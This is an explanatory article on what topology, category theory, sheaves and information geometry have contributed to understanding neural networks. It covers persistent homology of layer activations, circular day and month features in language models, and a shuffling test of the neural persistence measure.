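# Topology, category theory, sheaves and information geometry in the study of neural networks: what they have delivered

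## Networks, the four formalisms and how to judge what each delivers

Researchers have applied four branches of mathematics to artificial neural networks, the computer models behind most current artificial intelligence: topological data analysis, category theory, sheaf theory and information geometry. Mathematicians and statisticians developed all four for other purposes. Topological data analysis measures the shape of a cloud of data points. Category theory is a general language for structures and the maps between them. Sheaf theory studies how pieces of information attached to the parts of a space fit together. Information geometry treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space. Each is used as a formalism for neural networks, meaning a body of definitions and theorems brought in from another subject as a language or a tool.

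Engineers developed today's networks largely by trial and error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory, concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it plays little part in the field's daily practice. So there is room for new mathematics, but also a question of how to tell whether a given piece of it has helped.

### What a network is

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as one probability for each kind of animal the photograph might show. In between, the calculation runs through a series of layers. In the simplest design, the one that Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, take as their standard case, a layer multiplies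 the incoming list by a table of numbers (the weights), adds a second list (the biases), and then applies a fixed function φ to each entry separately:

$$a_l = \varphi(W_l\, a_{l-1} + b_l)$$

Here $a_{l-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W_l$ holds the weights and $b_l$ the biases. A common choice of φ replaces every negative number by zero. Some such bend is essential, because without it any stack of layers would collapse into a single multiplication and addition. The vector $a_l$ is the layer's activation for that input. (Many authors use the word for the single entries of the vector.)

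Ballester and colleagues draw a toy network with three input numbers, layers of four and two entries, and one output. It has 22 weights and 7 biases, for a total of 29 parameters, whereas large language models have billions.

Training sets the parameters. A loss function scores how wrong the network's output is on an example with a known answer, and the aim is a low average loss over a collection of such examples, the training data. Starting from random values, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

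$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the average loss, and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and people often picture it as walking downhill on a loss landscape, a surface with one horizontal direction for every parameter and the loss as its height. After many thousands of steps, training stops and the network is used on new inputs. The generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on the training data and on new data.

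### What people want explained

One puzzle is why training succeeds at all. A network's loss landscape has many valleys and flat stretches, so a rule that uses only the local slope could easily get stuck somewhere bad. Classical optimisation theory gives guarantees for landscapes shaped like a single bowl, yet networks mostly train well, and better than those guarantees would suggest.

The second puzzle is why trained networks generalise. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in many ways, some of which amount to storing the answers and would fail on new inputs. Yet ordinary training tends to find solutions that work on new inputs. Older learning theory bounds the generalisation gap for every function in a large class at once, but such a bound can be too loose to be useful, for example if it guarantees only that the error rate will stay below 100 per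 cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that these bounds may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

People also want to know which properties of a photograph or a sentence a network's activations represent, and how those properties are arranged. Accuracy scores do not answer this question. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* points out that two vision models with equal accuracy can differ considerably in how they handle unfamiliar or deliberately misleading images.

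Anyone with access to a network can record every weight, activation and gradient, so none of this difficulty comes from missing information. Simon and colleagues attribute it to complexity, since these quantities are many and interact nonlinearly. This access makes mathematical proposals about networks unusually easy to test, so there is less excuse than in cosmology for leaving one untested for years.

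### The four formalisms

Topologists study the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending. *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* (Hensel, Moor and Rieck, 2021) presents their basic problem as how to tell two spaces apart. Homology, one of their main tools, assigns to a shape algebraic objects that stay the same under any such deformation. The Betti numbers, which are derived from these objects, count the shape's connected components, loops and higher-dimensional holes. A circle and a disc each have one component, but only the circle has a loop, so stretching and bending cannot turn one into the other. Persistent homology adapts this idea to data, which arrive as scattered points, by recording the distance scales at which components, loops and voids appear and vanish. In a neural network, the points are most often activations, one for each input. Ballester and colleagues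 also list work on the graph of connections between neurons, the boundaries a network draws between classes of input, and the course of training.

Category theory began as a by-product of topology. By the 1940s mathematicians had several procedures for turning a space into an algebraic object, homology among them, and Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane wanted a precise way to compare them. In 1945 they defined functors, maps that carry objects to objects and arrows to arrows and respect composition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Theory* (1996), they introduced categories only as an auxiliary notion, to give each functor a definite source and target. Composition also links category theory to deep learning, since a layer is a map and a network is a chain of these maps. The formalism therefore applies to the architecture (the plan of which layers feed which)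 and to the training procedure, but hardly at all to the particular numbers in a trained network.

The French analyst Jean Leray developed sheaves in a prison camp for officers in Austria, where he spent the rest of the war after his capture in 1940. He feared that the Germans would put an expert in fluid dynamics to work, so he presented himself as a topologist and researched only topology for five years. According to Borel, Henkin and Lax, in *Jean Leray (1906–1998)*, he wanted to find topological invariants of a continuous map between two spaces, whereas earlier work had concentrated on invariants of a single space. The set of points that a map sends to a given point of the target can have a different shape for different target points. A sheaf tracks data that vary in this way by assigning an algebraic object to each part of a space, with rules for passing from a larger part to a smaller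 one. In deep learning the space is usually a graph, as Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sheaf theory*, and the networks process data laid out on graphs, such as molecules. A layer of such a network can be one step of a process that brings the data at neighbouring nodes closer to agreement.

Information geometry grew out of the question of how far apart two populations are. In 1943 C. R. Rao joined the Indian Statistical Institute, whose head, P. C. Mahalanobis, asked for an analysis of body measurements from different castes and tribes. The standard tool was Mahalanobis's own distance, which Rao thought appropriate only when the measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. In *Interview with Professor Calyampudi Radhakrishna Rao* (Nielsen, 2016), Rao recalled looking for a general formula and taking inspiration from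 Einstein's way of measuring distance. Rao's distance is based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change slightly. Harold Hotelling had independently had the same idea in 1930, and Shun-ichi Amari later gave the field its present form. Nielsen's *The Many Faces of Information Geometry* stresses that Rao's distance does not depend on the choice of parameters. For example, two bell curves are equally far apart whether a statistician records their spread as a standard deviation or as a variance. Many networks output probabilities, so each setting of their weights defines a probability distribution, and the formalism applies to the space of all possible weights.

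### Four grades of result

A theorem about networks can be true and hard to prove, yet add nothing to what people already knew. It helps to sort results by what people can do with them that they could not do before.

The lowest grade is restatement, where a result expresses known facts in new language and predicts nothing further. A mathematical restatement can still be useful, much as passengers may well make fewer mistakes when a bus company rewrites its timetable from the twelve-hour to the twenty-four-hour clock, even though the buses run at the same times. Ayzenberg and colleagues argue that rigorous foundations fix terminology, sharpen intuition and connect the practices of different fields. Where they are right, these benefits should eventually lead to higher-grade results.

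A description goes further, because it measures something. A hospital temperature chart, for example, records a real fact about the patient without identifying the cause of the fever. Scaling laws, the formulas for how loss falls as networks and training data grow, are well-known examples in deep learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that such a law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Simon and colleagues view these laws more favourably, comparing them to those of Kepler and Boyle, which physicists knew well before they could derive them. Both views seem reasonable, because a description is useful but easy to mistake for an explanation.

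Prediction here means getting something right in advance that a simpler method gets wrong. In weather forecasting, the guess that tomorrow will be like today takes no effort and is often correct, so a forecasting model gets credit only for the days on which it does better. That guess is the baseline, the simpler method or quantity that a new one must beat to show that its extra machinery matters. For a network, the baseline might be the number of parameters, the overall size of the weights, or the loss on a few examples kept back from training. A scaling law counts as prediction once somebody extrapolates with it and beats the obvious guess. Fair comparisons are not always possible. Hensel and colleagues declined to rank topological methods on tasks such as classification because the experimental set-ups differed too much from paper to paper.

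The top grade is use, where a result changes what practitioners do. Rao gives an example from a separate part of his work. A factory with seven machine settings, each either high or low, has 128 possible combinations. An orthogonal array picks out eight of them such that, for any two settings, all four pairings of high and low appear equally often. Eight trial runs are then enough to estimate the effect of each setting, provided the settings do not interact much. The Indian Statistical Institute's quality-control division took up the method, and Rao cites a *Forbes* article that called it "a new mantra" in American industry. The evidence for this grade is use by people who do not work on the formalism, such as these factory engineers, who had no stake in combinatorics.

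Each grade applies to a single result, so one branch of mathematics may have results at all four grades. A result does not always have to meet the lower grades to reach a higher one. For example, engineers sometimes adopt a new kind of layer because it lowers the loss, though no theory predicted that it would.

A grade can also change with time, because it records only what a result has delivered so far. Rieck, in *The Better Lesson?*, recalls that Yann LeCun described convolutional networks, which later transformed computer vision, in 1989, and that they overtook established methods only in 2012, when graphics processors had made the training practical. A reviewer in the 1980s could fairly have objected that they did not scale. Rieck asks for similar patience with geometry and topology. The history is a good reason not to treat a low grade as final, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight,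 and the same argument could be made for an idea that will never work.

### Explaining, designing, observing, intervening

Explaining an existing network and designing a new one are different tasks, though one theory can sometimes help with both. Aerodynamics, which developed after the first aeroplanes flew, led to better aircraft and to an understanding of how birds fly. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so that a cat in the corner is treated much like a cat in the centre. The mathematics of symmetry justifies that design, but this justification does not explain how a network without shared weights recognises cats. Ballester and colleagues make a similar distinction when they limit their survey to the analysis of networks and leave out most work that imposes a topological structure to improve them.

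The Gradient's article contains a clear case of design without explanation. Its author wanted a network that would separate two sources of variation in data, much as one might separate the species of an animal in a photograph from everything else about the picture. Forcing the data into a strict grid of species against everything else worked badly even on toy problems. A fibre bundle is a looser structure that looks like such a grid in any small region but may twist overall, as a Möbius band does. The author took the diagram of maps that defines a fibre bundle, replaced each map with a stack of layers, and added a loss term that penalised disagreement between two routes through the diagram. The definition guided the design of this network, but it doesn't explain what happens inside networks built in the ordinary way.

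Hensel and colleagues divide topological methods into observational ones, which examine the data or the model without directly influencing its architecture or training, and interventional ones, which change the architecture or training. Rieck, who credits the distinction to Michael Moor, extends it to any new tool in deep learning and gives an example of each from his own group's work. In the observational example, the group measured intrinsic dimension around the vectors that a language model uses to encode words and parts of words. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary near a given point (one, for a circle drawn in space). The measurements helped the group predict when further training would be wasted and better detect when a model had begun to memorise its data. The interventional example is a network for graph data. Most such networks pass messages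 between neighbouring nodes, which discards information about the graph's geometry. Rieck's group replaced the messages with differential forms, which are functions that measure volume. Training adjusts the exact shape of these functions.

The same quantity can serve as an observation or an intervention. Intrinsic dimension, for example, is an observation when it is measured during training, but becomes an intervention when the loss includes a penalty on it. The two uses require different evidence. An observational tool has to provide information that a quantity that is easier to compute, such as the loss on held-back examples, does not already contain. The obvious test of an interventional tool is to train the same network with and without the addition, using the same data and amount of computation. Even a clear improvement leaves some doubt about whether the mathematics is responsible,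 since an extra layer or penalty can help just by adding parameters or discouraging large weights. To rule out such explanations, the experimenter has to substitute a plain layer or penalty of the same size and check whether the improvement remains.

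## Topology of data as it passes through a network

Most topological work on networks is observational. Its natural baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which takes much less computation. PCA projects the activations onto the few directions in which they vary most so that they can be plotted, and a ring or a pair of clusters is often visible in the plot.

### Persistent homology and Mapper

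Persistent homology starts from a finite set of points and a way to measure the distance between them. Choose a scale ε and join every two points that lie at most ε apart. Wherever three points are all joined to each other, fill in the triangle; wherever four are, fill in the solid tetrahedron, and so on. Mathematicians call the result the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε. (Some authors join points up to 2ε apart, which halves every scale given below.)

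Counting the holes in this object is linear algebra. The boundary map $\partial_k$ sends each k-dimensional piece to its faces, so an edge goes to its two endpoints and a triangle to its three sides, and any face that turns up twice cancels. A set of edges with nothing left over after this cancellation forms closed paths. If filled triangles have exactly those edges as their boundary, the edges surround no hole. The k-th Betti number counts the independent closed sets that nothing fills:

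$$\beta_k = \dim \ker \partial_k - \operatorname{rank} \partial_{k+1}$$

The four corners of a unit square give a small example. Below ε = 1 no two corners are joined, so there are four components and no loops. At ε = 1 the four sides appear. The matrix $\partial_1$ now has four columns and rank 3, so the four corners form 4 − 3 = 1 component, and the kernel has dimension 1, spanned by the path around the square. There are no triangles yet, so $\beta_1 = 1$. At ε = √2 both diagonals appear. The six edges now contain three independent closed paths, but the four new triangles fill all three, so $\beta_1$ falls to 0.

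The output, called a barcode, is a list of intervals, or bars. Each bar runs from the scale at which a feature appears to the scale at which it vanishes. For the square, three components last from 0 to 1, one never vanishes, and the loop lasts from 1 to 1.41. Analysts usually treat long bars as real shape and short ones as sampling noise.

Mapper produces a graph for visual inspection. In its common form, the analyst picks a function on the data, such as height, divides its range into overlapping intervals and clusters the points within each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their clusters share points. For example, suppose the points lie on an upright circle and the analyst uses three height intervals. The bottom and top intervals each give one cluster and the middle interval gives two, one on each side, so the graph is a ring of four nodes. A different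 function, overlap or clustering method can give a different graph.

### Betti numbers layer by layer

The best-known use of persistent homology on networks tests the claim that a network classifies data by simplifying their topology. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) built three artificial datasets with known Betti numbers, each containing two entangled classes. In the first, nine discs sit in the nine holes of a larger disc. The second has nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class, so each class has nine components and nine loops. The third has nine sets, each a ball inside a shell inside a larger shell.

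They trained networks of four to ten layers, mostly 15 to 50 neurons wide, until the networks made no errors on the training data and almost none (about 0.01 per cent) on new points. The networks differed in their activation function φ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, leaky ReLU multiplies them by 0.2, and tanh maps all numbers into the range from −1 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. For each design, they collected at least 30 successful networks and computed the Betti numbers of one class after every layer, which took more than 10,000 homology computations in total.

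Layers stretch some regions and shrink others, so ordinary distances in different layers are hard to compare. The team therefore linked each point to its nearest neighbours (14 in the disc dataset, 35 in the others) and measured distance as the fewest links between two points. They chose the number of neighbours and the scale so that the input data gave the known Betti numbers, and kept both settings for all layers.

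In nearly every network, the Betti numbers fell to those of a single solid blob. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, which occasionally raised them for a layer or two. The loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest. In ten-layer networks the fall was spread over many layers, with little change in the first few, whereas in shallow networks most of it happened in the last layers. When networks were shallower than a certain depth, fewer training runs reached the required accuracy.

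For a test on real data, Naitzat and colleagues trained ten-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the zeros.

| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
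| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network that outputs almost exactly 0 for one class and 1 for the other has to gather each class together, so it is not much of a discovery that each class ends as one blob. The new information is how the classes change between input and output. But the different speeds are also visible in PCA projections of the same layers, as the paper notes, so the Betti numbers quantify a trend that the pictures already showed.

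Their explanation of the ranking is weaker. ReLU can send many points to one, while tanh is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, and no such map can change topology. In practice, they argue, tanh changes it only through rounding errors. But leaky ReLU is also a homeomorphism, and it has no flat stretches where rounding would merge points, yet networks that used it also ended with a single blob. Weight matrices that lose information may account for part of this. The rest is probably due to geometry. If a layer squeezes two components so close together that the chosen scale no longer separates them, the measured number of components drops even though no two points have merged.

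ReLU layers can also add holes to data. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on the size of ReLU network needed to turn a shape without holes into one with prescribed Betti numbers. The tendency of trained networks to reduce the number of holes therefore comes from the classification task rather than from the layers themselves.

### Linked rings in three dimensions

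Lim returned to the question six years later with a different invariant. Most of the 2020 networks had more neurons per layer than the data had dimensions, and an extra dimension is enough by itself to undo any entanglement: two interlocked rings come apart in four-dimensional space. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, removed this escape by fixing the width of every layer at three. They also replaced Betti numbers, which are the same for two rings whether these are interlocked or a mile apart, with the linking number. To compute it, draw both rings on paper, give each crossing between them a sign according to the directions of the strands, add the signs and halve the total. Two interlocked rings have linking number 1 or −1, and two separate rings have 0. (*Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, from 2025, also uses the theory of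 links to relate the shape of data to the width a network needs.)

Their main theorem is that no ReLU network of width three, however deep, can put two interlocked rings on opposite sides of a plane. Suppose one did. Each ring could then shrink to a point on its own side of the plane without touching the other, so the final linking number would be 0, and some layer must have changed it. Consider what a layer can do:

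- Multiplication by an invertible weight matrix deforms space as a whole, which can flip the sign of the linking number but not make it 0.
- A weight matrix that is not invertible flattens space onto a plane or a line. Flattened linked rings always intersect, and no later layer can separate two points that have become one.
- For the activation function, slide every point x in a straight line to φ(x). Since φ never decreases, two points that differ in some coordinate keep their order in that coordinate during the slide. The rings therefore cannot pass through each other on the way.

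The same argument holds for every continuous monotonic activation function, including tanh and leaky ReLU. This corrects the 2020 account by Naitzat and colleagues, which distinguished activation functions that are homeomorphisms from those that are not. ReLU is as powerless as tanh to undo linking, and what matters is whether the network can fold space.

Several common network components can produce a fold. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and since |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x), a ReLU layer with a skip connection can compute the absolute value, which folds the number line in half. GELU, an activation function common in language models, also produces a fold, because it dips slightly below zero before it rises. Ren and Lim prove that attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words, can approximate a fold. Adding one neuron per layer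 also removes the obstacle.

The experiments support this limit. On 6,000 points from two thickened interlocked rings, with 30 random starts at each depth, plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8 per cent accuracy on held-out points. With skip connections, the best run reached 100 per cent at every depth from three to eight layers. GELU networks also reached 100 per cent at some depths, but their average stayed near 90, so training usually missed a solution that exists in theory. The pattern was less clear in five dimensions with 50 pairs of linked spheres, where the best GELU network scored 84.8 per cent, plain ReLU 80.2 and ReLU with skip connections only 80.9. Skip connections are theoretically as capable as GELU, but the theorem covers only what a network can represent, not what training finds.

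The ceiling counts as a prediction under the four grades, since one would not have inferred it from the parameter count or the depth. It is harder to judge how much it matters outside three dimensions. Ren and Lim searched for links between classes of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection) after projecting the 3,072 pixel values down to three. On deer against dogs, a pair that was usually linked in this projection, networks whose activation functions have a fold were 1.2 percentage points more accurate than those without. On frogs against ships, which were seldom linked, the gap was 0.1 points. They present this only as a correlation. Accuracy on frogs and ships was already near 98 per cent, which left little room for a gap, and links in the three-dimensional projection need not exist in the full space. For narrow layers they recommend skip connections, attention or functions such as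 GELU, which many current networks already use for other reasons.

### Circles for days and months

The most striking shapes in language models are circles, which were found by researchers outside topology. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These vectors, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers grouped features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted them with PCA. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a ring in the right order. The researchers first picked out these three groups by eye. A statistical test for structure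 that does not split into simpler parts then ranked them between 9th and 28th out of 1,000.

A ring in a plot does not prove that the model uses it. To test this, the team asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2's activations form neat circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and others from the same year, reporting that Llama can arrange such concepts in a circle and still calculate by ordinary base-10 addition.

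Gupta and colleagues questioned whether the weekday ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases about rain or dust caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the ring changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, though they concede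 that part of the pattern comes from the model's tendency to output the names of days.

Persistent homology could not have settled this. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 produce a loop that appears at scale 0.87 and lasts until 1.95, and this long bar would have confirmed the circle despite the gaps between the points. The bars for the components would have shown the gaps, but interventions are needed to test whether a position in a gap has a meaning in the model. Homology also ignores some structure that a plot reveals. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that the ring of months ripples up and down in a third direction, but homology does not distinguish a rippled ring from a flat one.

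Mapper has had a more exploratory role. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online article, uses a commercial variant of Mapper to build a graph of sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2. One stretch runs from features for phrases such as "attributed to" through "connect" and "belong" to "in conjunction with", which the article interprets as increasingly explicit kinds of relationship. The article does not compare the graph with a plain list of each feature's nearest neighbours, which might well contain the same progression. A follow-up comment reports a more interesting finding. While preparing a public version of the code, a team member used the graph to find an unexpected large group of features that respond to the previous word, most of which an automatic labelling system had labelled wrongly. Ordinary clustering could perhaps have revealed this group too.

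### Discs and tori in modular addition

Small networks that learn clock arithmetic are a fairer test of topology, because the right answer is known. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by 59. Researchers had already analysed such networks with Fourier analysis and group theory, and reported that two designs, which differ in how they use attention, learn different algorithms, nicknamed the clock and the pizza. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two designs learn different algorithms.

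They began with a Fourier transform, which sorts the neurons of the first layer into groups by frequency f. Earlier work had found that each neuron in a group computes, before its activation function, roughly

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + u) + \cos(\theta_b + v), \qquad \theta_a = 2\pi f a / 59$$

where the phases u and v differ from neuron to neuron. If u = v in every neuron, trigonometry gives

$$N(a,b) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos u - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin u$$

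The whole group then depends on only two numbers, the two sums in brackets, which trace out a disc as a and b vary. If u and v are independent, the group depends on four numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle. Each angle runs around its own circle, so the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

The PCA results matched the formula. In both attention designs, and in a simpler network that adds its two inputs, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. In a network that places the inputs side by side, four directions accounted for about a quarter each. The team then applied persistent homology to 100 networks of each design at each of three depths. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). The first layers were mostly discs in the attention designs and the network that adds its inputs, and tori in the network that places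 them side by side. Later layers tended towards a circle, which is the shape of the answer. The two attention designs gave nearly identical results throughout.

Homology confirmed what Fourier analysis and a short calculation had predicted. The method is still useful, because nobody can look directly at a torus in four dimensions, and counting holes automatically saves researchers from inspecting hundreds of plots. But some counts were wrong. In many networks the method classified the final output as a disc, and in every such case that the team checked by hand, the output was a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect.

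### Scale, noise and cost

The topology measured for handwritten zeros depends heavily on the scale. In the table, the input's total Betti number is 525 at scale 1.5, 6 at 2.5 and 1 at 3.5, which leaves the network nothing to simplify. Naitzat and colleagues could choose the scale that gave the known answer for their artificial data, but real data has no known answer to calibrate against. Barcodes are meant to avoid this choice by covering all scales, but someone still has to decide how long a bar must be to count as a feature.

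A single stray point can erase a loop. For example, a point at the centre of the unit square is about 0.71 from each corner, so it is already connected to all four corners when the sides appear at scale 1. Each side immediately forms a filled triangle with the centre, and the loop never exists. Researchers therefore often remove outliers first, as Naitzat and colleagues did for several of their real datasets, but this step can also alter the result.

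Noise obscures loops more in high dimensions. Suppose the four corners of a unit square lie in a space of 1,000 dimensions and each coordinate carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise adds about 20 to every squared distance, so the sides now measure about √21 = 4.58 and the diagonals about √22 = 4.69. The loop survives until the scale has grown by about 2 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without noise. The squared distances also fluctuate by around 0.9, nearly as much as the difference of 1 between the squared side and the squared diagonal, so in many samples no loop forms at all. Averaging over many inputs reduces the noise, as does first projecting the data onto a few principal components. Naitzat and colleagues, for instance, used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the digit images from 784 dimensions to 50. But if homology can detect a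 loop only after PCA has isolated the right directions, PCA deserves much of the credit for finding it.

Measuring topology also takes a lot of computation. The 3,481 input pairs of the modular addition task can form about seven billion triangles. In the 2020 study, training a network took ten minutes at most, while computing a single Betti number took up to half an hour in the wider networks, and the persistent homology needed to choose a scale took more than 80 minutes. The study described direct analysis of standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 as largely out of reach. Programs save time by stopping at a small scale or by using a subset of the points, which makes the result depend more heavily on the sample.

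### From a loop back to its inputs

A barcode lists only the scales at which features such as loops appear and disappear. It does not identify the inputs that form a loop, which is usually what someone studying a language model wants to know. There is no unique set of inputs to report, because two closed paths count as the same in homology whenever filled triangles lie between them. Mapper avoids this problem because each node in its graph is a cluster of known points.

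*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) restores the connection for components. At each layer, the software follows labelled inputs as clusters merge with growing scale. It displays the result in linked diagrams, so a user can see at which depth a network separates cats from dogs and whether noise in the images undoes the separation. Athreya and Rosen deliberately leave out loops because they consider the separation of classes a matter of clusters. Without loops, however, the topological part of the method is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, an old statistical technique that repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters, so only the display is new.

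Ren and Lim's search for links returns actual loops of images. They used one, between birds and deer, to check where GELU's advantage over ReLU lies. GELU led by 6.5 percentage points on the 31 test images closest to the loop, against 1.6 over all 2,000. This is the right kind of test because it ties a topological feature to particular errors, but a 6.5-point gap on 31 images is a difference of only two images.

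Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use the summary to edit activations. They start with concepts named by a person. Each concept gets a score for how well a simple classifier can recover it from the activations, and each pair gets a score for how much removing one concept damages the other. Persistent homology of the resulting graph gives one bar per concept. A user can then request a change, such as a lower score for an unwanted concept, and an optimiser adjusts the activations until their bars match the request. When Pont and Garth used this method to disentangle concepts before applying existing methods for erasing them, accuracy on the group of inputs with the lowest accuracy rose by 21.89 points on average. This gain is relative to the erasure methods alone, so it does not show how much the bars contributed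 beyond the scores and the additional optimisation. The bars again record only how components merge, and no one has yet offered a comparable way to edit a loop.

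## Topological measures of how well a network generalises

Two attempts to judge a network without test data also use bars for connected components. Neural persistence reduces a network's weights to one number, and persistent homology dimension does the same for the path the weights follow during training. The original experiments were encouraging for both measures. Other researchers later repeated the experiments and compared each measure with simpler quantities.

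### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treat each layer as a graph in which every input has an edge to every output. A large weight, whether positive or negative, counts as a strong connection, so edges appear in order from the largest weight to the smallest. The calculation for one layer goes as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
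2. Start at threshold 1 with all the layer's nodes unconnected, then lower the threshold and add each edge when the threshold reaches its weight w.
3. If the new edge joins two separate components, record a bar of length 1 − w. If it joins nodes that already hang together, ignore it.
4. Square the lengths of the bars, add them and take the square root.

Dividing the result by the largest value possible for a layer's size makes layers of different sizes comparable. The network's score is the average over its layers. Rieck and colleagues point out that the edges that produce bars are those of the maximum spanning tree, the loop-free set of connections that joins all the nodes and has the greatest total weight.

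Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and normalised weights 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The four edges form a ring, so the three strongest join all four nodes wherever they sit, and the edge of weight 0.2 merely closes the ring. The bars have lengths 0, 0.2 and 0.5. One component never merges with another, so its bar needs an end by convention. In the paper's pseudocode for convolutional layers, this bar runs from 1 to 0 and so has length 1:

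$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.5^2} = \sqrt{1.29} \approx 1.14$$

Dividing by the maximum, √3, gives 0.66. The paper is inconsistent about the last bar, since the proof of its upper bound implies that the bar ends at the layer's smallest weight. The example would then give √0.93, or about 0.96. The first convention adds the same constant to every layer, so it doesn't affect which of two layers of equal size scores higher.

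The main application is early stopping. A network that trains for too long may start to memorise its examples, so practitioners often hold back a validation set and stop once the loss on it has not improved for a while. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped once neural persistence had not risen for a while, so every example could be used for training. They simulated both rules on 100 training runs with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, under 625 combinations of burn-in time and patience. On average, the topological rule stopped half an epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and gave an accuracy 0.08 percentage points lower. It was also steadier when most of the labels were wrong, while the validation rule stopped training late or never. Results were more erratic on CIFAR-10 photographs, and in a convolutional network the topological rule reduced accuracy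 by up to 4 percentage points.

High neural persistence does not indicate a good network. Rieck and colleagues gave some small networks a high neural persistence before training, and those that finished between 0.9 and 0.95 had validation accuracies from 10 to 86 per cent. The stopping rule uses only when the value levels off. They tested one simpler signal, the overall size of the weights, and it never triggered a stop. They took this as a sign that neural persistence captures something otherwise hidden among the weights, but they did not test the variance of the weights.

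### A test by shuffling

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural persistence measures structure in a network's weights. They trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers on three datasets of small images, as well as single-layer linear classifiers, and shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights, including its variance, but destroys any pattern in which nodes the large weights connect. If neural persistence measures structure, shuffling should change its value.

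Shuffling the weights within a layer changed neural persistence a lot in linear classifiers. In deep networks it changed the value for the first layer in most cases, but the change in later layers was mostly below 0.02, which is about the variation between random starts. Statistical tests did not distinguish the shuffled later layers from the originals. Among networks of the same design trained on the same images, the logarithm of the variance of the weights accounted for 93 to almost 100 per cent of the differences in neural persistence.

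The reason is that the spanning tree contains every node's strongest edge, so the score depends mainly on the largest weight in each row and column of the weight matrix. When large weights are scattered at random, these maxima depend only on the overall size of the weights. In trained networks the average normalised weight and the variance fall together, which lowers the maxima, lengthens the bars and raises neural persistence.

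The positions of the weights affect the score only when large weights cluster. Suppose a layer with three inputs and three outputs has four weights of 1 and five of 0. If the four large weights connect just two inputs with two outputs, the fourth closes a ring without connecting a new node, so the tree needs two edges of weight 0 and the score is √3. If each large weight connects a new node, the tree needs only one such edge and the score is √2. The variance is the same in both cases. First layers show this clustering, probably because some pixels are more informative than others, but later layers do not.

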